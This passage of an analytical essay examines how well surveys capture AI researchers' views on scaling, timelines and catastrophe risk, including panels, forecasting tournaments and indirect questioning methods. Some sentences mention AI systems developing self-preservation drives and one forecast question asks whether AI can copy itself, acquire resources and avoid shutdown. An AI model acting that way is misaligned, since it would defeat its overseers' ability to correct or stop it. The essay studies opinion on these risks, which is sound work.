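| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
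| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

Across all 32 statements, the average guess missed by about 12 points. It was within two points of the actual figure for three of the four statements about AGI and major risks, including the one about catastrophe. So in 2022, language researchers as a group seem to have known roughly how many of them took catastrophe seriously, but they were badly wrong about how many believed in scaling.

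Some of the large misses may reflect uncertainty, as may the guesses of 50% about machine minds, because the average guesses about scaling, other sciences, ethics and dubious research were all close to the middle. Michael and colleagues also mention this possibility. By Miller's definition, a group that doesn't know what its members believe isn't in pluralistic ignorance.

But uncertainty can't explain the guesses on three related statements. Half of the respondents thought that representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and the average guess was 38%. For methods with built-in expert knowledge, 51% thought the same, and the average guess was 37%. And 61% thought that at least one of the most-cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on linguistics or cognitive science, while the average guess was 42%. Uncertainty would have pulled the guesses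 toward 50%, but all three averages were well below 50% when the true figures were 50% or higher. In each case, respondents overestimated their field's support for pure scaling. Together with the 47% guess, these results are good evidence of a shared error. If the error came entirely from differences in how often people spoke, and contacts were random, believers in scaling would have had to speak more than four times as often as everyone else.

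Individual respondents did much worse than the group. The longer first version of Michael and colleagues' paper breaks down respondents' average error by how confident they said they were. The 5% who called themselves completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 points, the most of any group. Those who were only slightly confident did best, missing by 18.5. On the published results, a respondent who ticked "40–60%" every time would have missed by only about 17. So a researcher's claim that "nobody I know believes that" is very weak evidence about the field, however confident the researcher sounds.

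The accurate average guess on catastrophe counts against the idea that many language researchers were worried in 2022 but hid it. If worried researchers had spoken half as often as the rest, the model above would predict an average guess of 22% to 25%, well below the actual average of 37%. However, the average would also be 37% if half the respondents had no idea and ticked the middle range while the other half guessed 24% on average. Individual guesses can vary widely around a fairly accurate average. On government regulation of the field's systems, the average guess was 35% and the true share was 41%, yet 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth would agree.

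These guesses predate ChatGPT. Miller notes that people's impressions of what others in their society believe tend to lag behind changes in private beliefs. If worry about AI has grown since then, researchers may now underestimate their colleagues' worry, even if they judged it correctly in 2022. The newer guesses about machine minds, which Dreksler and colleagues collected in 2024 and Caviola and Saad in 2025, can't show whether this has happened, because they concern a different belief and err in different directions.

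### Could the guesses be right and the sample wrong?

When researchers' guesses about their colleagues differ from the survey's results, the guesses may be accurate. Perhaps 47% of language researchers did believe in scaling, as respondents guessed, and the survey mostly reached people who didn't. Michael and colleagues' sample overrepresented the United States, where 58% of respondents lived, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. Academics made up 73% of respondents and were probably overrepresented too.

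For skew in who responded to explain the whole gap on scaling, people who disagreed with the statement would have to be 4.3 times as likely to take the survey as people who agreed. For the gap on other sciences, supporters would have to be four times as likely to take it as opponents. Selection that strong would be surprising in a survey of general opinions about the field, which covered topics as varied as carbon footprints and anonymous peer review.

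The differences between groups of respondents point the same way. Among academics, 85% agreed with making more use of other sciences, compared with 68% of people in industry. Agreement would therefore be well above the guess of 53% even in a field made up entirely of industry researchers, if they thought like those respondents. The split was wider on whether private firms have too much influence, with 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry agreeing. In a field divided equally between the two, 70% would agree, which is still above the guess of 61%. Some respondents may also have expected more of the other participants to come from industry, which would have lowered their guesses.

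Women were much more likely than men to think linguistic structure is necessary (65% against 42%), and respondents' guess of 38% was close to the men's figure. The sample's share of women roughly matched the field's, so sampling can't explain the low guess. Respondents guessed as if they had heard mostly from men, which may well have been true.

A skewed sample can also make a guess look more accurate than it was. Asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language, respondents guessed that 49% would agree, and 51% did. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers know their field is divided. But 61% of the Americans agreed, compared with 31% of the Europeans. If the sample had contained the right proportion of Americans, and the people replacing them had answered like the Europeans, about 44% would have agreed, making the guess five points too high instead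 of two too low. The same calculation for the question about catastrophe would require knowing how the missing researchers in Asia would have answered. The team chose not to reweight its results, partly because the few people from Asia who responded were probably unlike those who didn't.

The wording of the scaling statement could also produce a gap, even without skew or ignorance. Respondents were asked whether existing techniques will suffice for "any important real-world problem", which is an extreme claim. They may have taken those words literally when giving their own opinion but estimated the size of the pro-scaling camp when guessing about others. Michael and colleagues reply that vague or loaded wording should affect opinions and guesses equally. That seems too hasty, because people know the reservations behind their own answer but not those behind other people's. Still, the wording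 seems unlikely to account for the whole 30 points, and it doesn't explain the guesses about linguistic structure, where the statement was milder.

So researchers probably do misjudge their colleagues' views on scaling, but by less than 30 points. Comparing respondents' guesses with the actual answers can also help identify those who know something that most don't.

### Two clusters of opinion

If researchers' guesses about their colleagues depend on their circles, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) might describe those circles. Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. Most of the people emailed were NeurIPS authors, and the rest were about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and the members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Field concluded that experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one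 that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But the clusters are groups of statements rather than people. Field linked two statements when the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Before reading any arguments, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with statements from both clusters. Michael and colleagues similarly found that the strongest pattern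 in their data, attitudes to scaling, accounted for less than 12% of the variation, and they warned against sorting researchers into camps.

Field asked respondents how well they knew various ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but its table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it.) Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The respondents who worried least about catastrophe also knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence.

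Better explanations of the basic concepts may help, as Field suggests, but the correlation could equally arise because worried people seek out the literature. The safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, also contribute to the correlation, because most of them came from one fellowship where people learn the vocabulary and tend to share the concern.

These results don't show whom respondents talk to, because Field didn't ask about their colleagues, friends or co-authors. Nor did Field ask how common respondents thought their own views were. The groups of researchers who talk to each other may not match the groups who agree. To find out, a survey team would have to ask each respondent to name a few people they discuss AI with, and then survey those people too. The team could then measure how much of the homophily in the example above really exists. Nobody seems to have done this for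 opinions about AI risk.

### What insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

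Several people then backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gave his estimate of more than 10% in this exchange, wrote that Coxon was correct. Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

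Critics called such warnings hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favors them. This charge fits Coxon poorly, because Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before any of the company's shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon did still own a stake in OpenAI. Four months is little time to learn what senior staff think, but Hubinger and Marks, who confirmed parts of the account, lead teams at Anthropic.

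If Coxon reported these conversations accurately, some senior people held back part of what they thought when they spoke to the press. They may not have misled their colleagues, since Coxon was a colleague and heard the fear directly. If this is typical, people inside the companies know about the worry, while outsiders, including university researchers who rely on public statements, have a false picture. There could then be pluralistic ignorance across the whole field even if people inside a few companies are well informed about what their colleagues believe.

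Readers also can't tell from the testimony how many people held back. Suppose a company has 100 senior researchers and ten of them softened their public statements. A junior colleague might meet several of the ten and truthfully report that "many" did so, and would report the same thing if 70 had. Estimating the share would require knowing how many people Coxon talked to, how Coxon came to know them, and how many expressed no fear.

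The people who spoke up afterward don't fill that gap. Those who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to post that week, but an Anthropic employee who thought the warning exaggerated would have had to contradict a popular thread, several colleagues and, before long, the chief executive. Skeptics may stay quiet at a company known for its concern about safety. Anthropic's staff could be overestimating how worried their colleagues are, for much the same reason that Vassar's students overestimated how liberal their college was.

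Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). These remarks are hard to reconcile with a single belief shared by "the people building AI". Marks's claim about seniority is also hard to extend beyond the companies, because in ESPAI's 2023 round, respondents with long experience were no more likely than the rest to give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. Marks could still be right about the companies, whose senior staff may differ from senior academics and see unreleased models.

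Some of these views were already public. Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 10% and 25%, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hubinger's "more than 10%" wouldn't have stood out among the anonymous answers to the 2023 ESPAI, in which 47% of those asked about AI advances in general gave at least 10%. But Hubinger's figure covers a single decade, which makes it much more alarming than the same number without a time limit. For anyone who had read the surveys, the news in September was mainly which people were willing to state such views under their own names.

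The employees' letter of July 2026 is better evidence on numbers, because it gives a minimum count of supporters. Nolan reports that it had more than 1,300 signatures by 9 September, up from the 1,171 mentioned earlier. Some later signers may have been waiting to see whether others agreed, as one would expect if people had underestimated their colleagues' support. Others may have been on holiday in July. The signatures also don't show how many employees expect extinction, since an employee could want the pacing tools without expecting it, or expect it and think the letter useless.

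Employees may have become more cautious since then. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

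An outsider can't tell which account is right, but what employees say also depends on which one they believe. Those who think their colleagues lost their jobs for raising concerns may say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate, while those who believe OpenAI may carry on as before. We can't infer from the case how many employees have concerns they aren't voicing.

AI Impacts could ask respondents in an anonymous survey whether they have ever told colleagues, or said in public, how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose 20% of those who put the chance at 10% or higher had done so, compared with 40% of those who gave lower estimates. Worried researchers would then be half as likely as the others to have shared their estimates. The example at the start lacks this ratio, which can't be worked out from the testimony of people who have decided to speak.

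### How large such errors get, and whether correcting them helps

Psychologists have measured how far people misjudge each other's views on climate change and the effect of pointing this out, which gives some idea of what to expect among AI researchers. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in eleven countries in September and October 2022. In every country, people underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who held pro-climate views, with the gap ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The language researchers' average error of 12 points falls within that range, so their expertise didn't obviously make them better judges of one another's views.

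Indonesia also had the smallest majority for these views among the eleven countries, at 71%, and Brazil the largest, at 88%. This pattern is expected if people hedge their guesses toward the middle, and Geiger and colleagues note that people generally underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. Part of what looks like a social phenomenon may therefore come from how people guess percentages. The same habit would make researchers overestimate how common any rare opinion is in their field, such as the belief that AI catastrophe is certain or the belief that it is impossible.

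Geiger and colleagues then told some participants who believed in climate change how many people in their country agreed with them. This made almost no difference to their willingness to change how they live or to their support for government action. They became very slightly more willing to express their opinion, by an estimated 0.05 on a standardized scale, but the 90% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no effect. Some earlier experiments found larger effects, and the team suspects this is partly because those experiments used invented figures that overstated the consensus.

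AI researchers might respond differently from the public to learning what their peers believe, since they know their colleagues and depend on them for jobs and peer review. A researcher who avoids a topic because the field supposedly scorns it has more to gain from learning the truth than a citizen does from learning what the neighbors think. The correction is simple for scaling, because nearly everyone who doubted it in 2022 was in a larger majority than they probably realized.

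Catastrophe is a harder case because the average guess in 2022 was already right, so publishing the true figure could only correct individuals, and it would push them in opposite directions. With the amount of homophily in the example, a worried language researcher would have thought that 68% of colleagues considered a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, and an unworried one would have thought 18%. The unworried researcher would learn from the true figure, 36%, that the concern is twice as common as it seemed, and the worried one would learn that most of the field disagrees. Geiger and colleagues expected that climate skeptics might speak up less after learning that they were in the minority, and AI researchers who worry about catastrophe could react the same way.

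## Which survey designs have proved more trustworthy

A survey of AI researchers can go wrong because of who answers, how they read the questions, how little thought they give their answers, or what they prefer not to reveal. Each design below addresses only some of these problems. Survey teams have already tried several of the designs on AI researchers. Two others have worked on voters and psychologists, but we can only guess how well they would work on AI researchers.

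### What ESPAI's precautions achieved

Giving random groups different versions of a question takes little extra effort and is very good at exposing wording effects. This method showed that the expected wait for HLMI doubles when respondents supply probabilities instead of years. A team using only one version would have published one of those estimates without knowing about the other. But random assignment can't show which version is closer to what people think, and it tests only the wordings that the team includes. ESPAI's 2023 questions about catastrophe, for example, didn't include a version that asked for odds.

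ESPAI sends everyone on a list a vaguely worded invitation that offers payment. This addresses a different error, the tendency of people with strong opinions to volunteer. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which suggests a response rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, so ESPAI's 15% in 2023 is good for its size. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, so it is unlikely that activists produced the headline result. Still, 85% of the people contacted didn't answer, and their views are unknown.

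### Asking the same people every month

When two ESPAI rounds give different results, either opinion has changed or different people have answered. Researchers can tell which by surveying the same people repeatedly. The main panel of this kind for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel whose organizers wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated papers, economists, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, then added 172 names that invitees recommended. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, only 76 were computer scientists, another 76 worked in the AI industry and 119 worked on policy. The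 panel's median is therefore the view of a mixed group of prominent people, not of AI researchers alone.

The mix of respondents may matter little for forecasts of progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar answers, with about as many differences as chance would produce. But each group had only roughly 70 to 120 people, so the team could easily have missed modest differences.

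Even carefully chosen experts often don't take part. The organizers' lists, excluding recommended names, contained 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed a survey. That 7% response rate was less than half of ESPAI's in 2023. The rate was 11% among policy experts but 3.5% among people listed for their work in industry, whom surveys of published authors are also most likely to miss.

Murphy and colleagues checked whether participants differed in outlook from those invited, which few survey teams can do. Among respondents to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. If everyone had come from the same list, people with such ties would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as others. Paul Christiano had guessed that views on AI risk changed the chance of answering ESPAI by a factor of about 1.5. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because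 the panel asks for years of work and took some members through recommendations. The team also counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having these ties. Still, the result shows that selection by outlook can be stronger than Christiano expected.

The team corrected for this by weighting the answers so that respondents resembled the invitees in experience, age, gender, education, continent, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top AI lab. Weighting reduced the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and hardly changed the forecasts, which is good evidence that the overrepresentation of this group didn't drive the results on AI progress. It also raised the share from top labs from 8% to 16%, close to their 18% share of invitees. However, the correction assumes that lab employees who joined think like those who declined, and an employee who is free to discuss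 AI forecasts every month may not be typical.

### Paying for careful answers

Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, which works out to about $167 per survey. They can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, compared with about 16 minutes for all of ESPAI.

The accuracy prizes use scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30 if they say 60% to sound an alarm.

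Prizes for accuracy give panelists a financial reason not to use forecasts to express hopes or fears, but only when the organizers can score the answers soon. They can't award a prize this year for an accurate forecast about 2100. Money doesn't guarantee careful forecasts either. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his own forecasts for it as "rushed".

On many questions, the panel also asks experts for a middle estimate and for values they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. This lets the team separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people, and the two contributed about equally to the total variation. ESPAI collects similar information about timelines, but its headline date shows neither the uncertainty nor the disagreement.

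### What changed in nine months

The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. Most of those who left early probably found the work more demanding than they had expected. Their departure would bias the results if, for example, people with little interest in AI's long-term effects were the first to leave.

Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026) repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50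 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Since these were the same people, a change in who answered can't explain the increase.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. This is only weak evidence that they had stable opinions, because most answers were close to 8 to begin with. If answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 levels, two people chosen at random would also be within one level of each other about three-quarters of the time. The correlation between participants' first and second answers would be more informative. If people who gave high answers in 2025 did so again in 2026, they probably weren't making them up on the spot.

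The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

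"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would mislead because it omits the assumption. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is rough, since few experts will have given exactly the median answer to both questions. Experts were asked for a probability here, unlike in the question about scenarios that the institute at first misreported.

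The panel's date is also later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, which is odd for two reasons. The panel answered more than two years after ESPAI's 2023 respondents, following a period of rapid progress. Its definition of AGI also leaves out physical work, while HLMI includes every task and so should take longer. The panel differs from ESPAI in both its members and its question format, and existing results can't show which matters more. Asking a random group of ESPAI respondents the panel's question could show which does.

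### A precise disaster

A panel can ask about a subject again with better questions. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, replaced the vague "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with a measurable event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

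AI experts in the institute's 2022 tournament had given a median of 12% for almost the same event, without assuming rapid progress. The later survey's figure was no higher, even though AI had improved greatly in between. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, since many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. A clear definition of the event makes such comparisons possible, but differences between the groups can still affect the results.

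Most questions in the next wave were about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Across the two waves, experts expected faster progress to bring both greater benefits and greater danger. A survey about danger alone would have missed the expected benefits.

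### Careful forecasts that were too slow

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In Wave 8, the median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

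Panelists did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. But they often expected advances in AI's abilities years later than they happened, even though they were well paid, well informed and rewarded for accuracy. The panel is a good record of what its members believed in a given month, but a much less reliable guide to what AI will do.

### Making people argue

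Accuracy prizes are least useful for questions about human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also had to explain their forecasts and try to persuade one another.

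In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast alone before working in teams, some of which mixed experts with superforecasters. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. After four months, the experts and superforecasters had not changed each other's views much, and the experts remained far more worried about AI.

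Karger and colleagues think people looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which is consistent with false consensus. This explanation seems plausible, but the pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI is fairly safe now and will become dangerous later.

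Short-term accuracy hasn't settled whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about forecasting, suggested a simpler reason why participants' views had not shifted. Many may never have encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months may not have been enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other topics. A second study tested this by giving people much more time to consider AI alone.

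### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks they read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published the results in March 2024:

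| | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
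| Chance that AI causes severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The worried experts' median fell by five percentage points, while the skeptics' rose by 0.02 percentage points. The arguments don't account for the whole drop among the worried experts. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk during the study, after the release of GPT-4.

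Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would go from being very capable to being in charge, and the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The skeptics' figure for existential catastrophe was also low because the definition required extinction, or a collapse that leaves humanity with fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. Comfortable but permanent rule by AI wouldn't count, though some of ESPAI's respondents may well have included it in their 5%.

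A low risk estimate didn't always mean a lack of concern. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two sides partly disagree about how large a risk has to be before it is alarming, so someone who reads only the medians would wrongly conclude that one side is worried and the other isn't.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Surveys taken in 2030 may therefore find the same disagreement, even if everyone has seen the same events.

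### Settled belief and true belief

Views that survive this much argument are unlikely to be non-attitudes. Someone who typed 5% because it seemed small has no reason to defend it, and after reading the evidence for a few days could easily end up at 0.1% or 20%. The skeptics spent about 300 times as long on the question as a typical respondent spends on the whole of ESPAI, and they ended almost where they started. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group could also summarize the other's arguments well. (A commenter on that post objected that the skeptics had left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.)

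People may have less flattering reasons for not changing their estimates. They remember their first number and may not want to look inconsistent, especially after the organizers have grouped them as "skeptics". They may also be loyal to friends who share their view. Participants said it would be especially informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. That could reflect loyalty or a sensible respect for the judgment of people they trust, and the study doesn't show which. Either way, the belief is stable, so a survey that records it measures something real about the person.

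The two groups' final medians of 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group is badly wrong. Both groups held firm, so holding firm can't be a sign of accuracy here.

The study also doesn't show that ordinary AI researchers have settled views. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it had no use for anyone without an opinion. Only a tenth of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A shorter version of the study with, say, 100 randomly chosen ESPAI respondents would be more revealing. If their estimates shifted in all directions after ten hours of reading, that would suggest that many of the original answers had little basis.

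Debate between opponents sometimes changes people's beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on a study with an intellectual opponent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, while the people debating AI extinction had only arguments and forecasts, which may be why their beliefs changed so little.

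### Hiding the answer in a count

None of these designs helps much if researchers have a clear opinion but don't want to admit it. Anonymity helps only if respondents trust it. A list experiment offers more protection because the survey team never learns any individual's answer.

Suppose a team wants to know how many AI researchers have publicly played down their fears. It randomly divides the respondents into two groups and gives one group three harmless statements, such as "I have lived in more than one country". The other group gets the same three plus "I have told the public that AI is safer than I think it is". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.6, the difference of 0.2 means about 20% have played down their fears, but nobody can tell which ones. The team should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person,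 because anyone who answers "four" reveals the secret.

The list experiment has done well in a test outside AI research. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure. The list experiment came closer to the official result, and two other indirect methods came closer still.

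The price of secrecy is noise. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, and counts that have a standard deviation of one item, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 1,000 people has a margin of about three points. In the example, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. If 10% admitted to it when asked directly, the team couldn't tell whether the other researchers were hiding anything. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 9,600 respondents, more than twice as many as any survey of AI researchers has analyzed. Choosing harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person would help, because people's counts would then vary less.

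That makes list experiments a poor choice for a general survey, especially since researchers' guesses about their colleagues gave little sign of widespread hidden worry in 2022 or hidden belief in machine minds in 2024. They would be more useful for a large group with an unusually strong reason to keep quiet. Employees of AI companies might now be such a group, but a single company may have too few researchers for a useful result.

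### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards people for honesty on questions that have no checkable answer. Respondents give their own opinion and guess how others will answer. They earn a high score if their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted, and they earn additional points for accurate guesses.

The score for an opinion is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the average predicted share. Prelec uses a geometric average, but the ordinary one is close enough to show how the scoring works. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 17% agreed that scaling would solve practically any important problem, while the average guess was 47%. Agreeing would have scored log(0.17/0.47), or about −1.0, and disagreeing would have scored log(0.83/0.53), or about +0.45.

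This seems to penalize believers in scaling for being honest, but they couldn't have known that beforehand. The method relies on false consensus. Suppose people who hold a view think 70% of the field shares it, while everyone else thinks 20% does. A holder who trusts the 70% figure expects the average guess to be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%. Admitting the view should then score log(0.70/0.55), or about +0.24, and denying it log(0.30/0.45), or about −0.41. The holder therefore expects to score higher by answering honestly, even if that estimate of the field is wrong.

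The incentive to answer truthfully weakens when people have other information about their colleagues. A believer in scaling who had read the survey's results, and expected that others hadn't, could score higher by pretending to disagree. If everyone had read them, their guesses would match the true share giving each answer, and both answers would score about zero.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on academic psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They emailed 5,964 psychologists at US universities, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised all participants a donation to charity on their behalf, and told some that its size would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by Prelec's method.

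| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63% | 67% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27% | 35% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Hardly anyone would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. But the survey only linked to the article about the scoring formula and didn't show the formula itself, so much of the effect may have come from telling participants that lying would cost a charity money. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz later criticized the study's questions as ambiguous, a problem that paying for honesty can't fix.

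The method would be harder to judge with AI researchers. Psychologists who hide something are nearly always hiding misconduct, so more admissions mean more honesty. AI researchers might be embarrassed to admit either that they fear extinction or that they don't, depending on their laboratory. If truth serum raised the median risk estimate from 5% to 8%, the team couldn't be sure that the answers were more honest.

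No published survey of AI researchers appears to have used a list experiment or Bayesian truth serum. The nearest attempts ask respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions without paying for answers that prove more common than predicted, as the NLP survey did, or reward people for predicting what a panel will say. An AI survey that already asks respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions could try Bayesian truth serum fairly cheaply by promising the reward to a random half of them.

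### The designs compared

| Error | Design | Tried on AI researchers? | Evidence that it helps | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording changes the answer | Randomly assigned versions | Yes | Exposed a doubling of the wait for HLMI | Doesn't show which version is right |
| People with strong views volunteer | Paid, vague invitation to a full list | Yes | Same median risk among people who had thought little about the subject | Most people still don't answer |
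| A new sample looks like a change of opinion | Repeated panel | Yes, among other experts | Measured change in the same 264 people over nine months | Low uptake, early dropout and hand-picked members |
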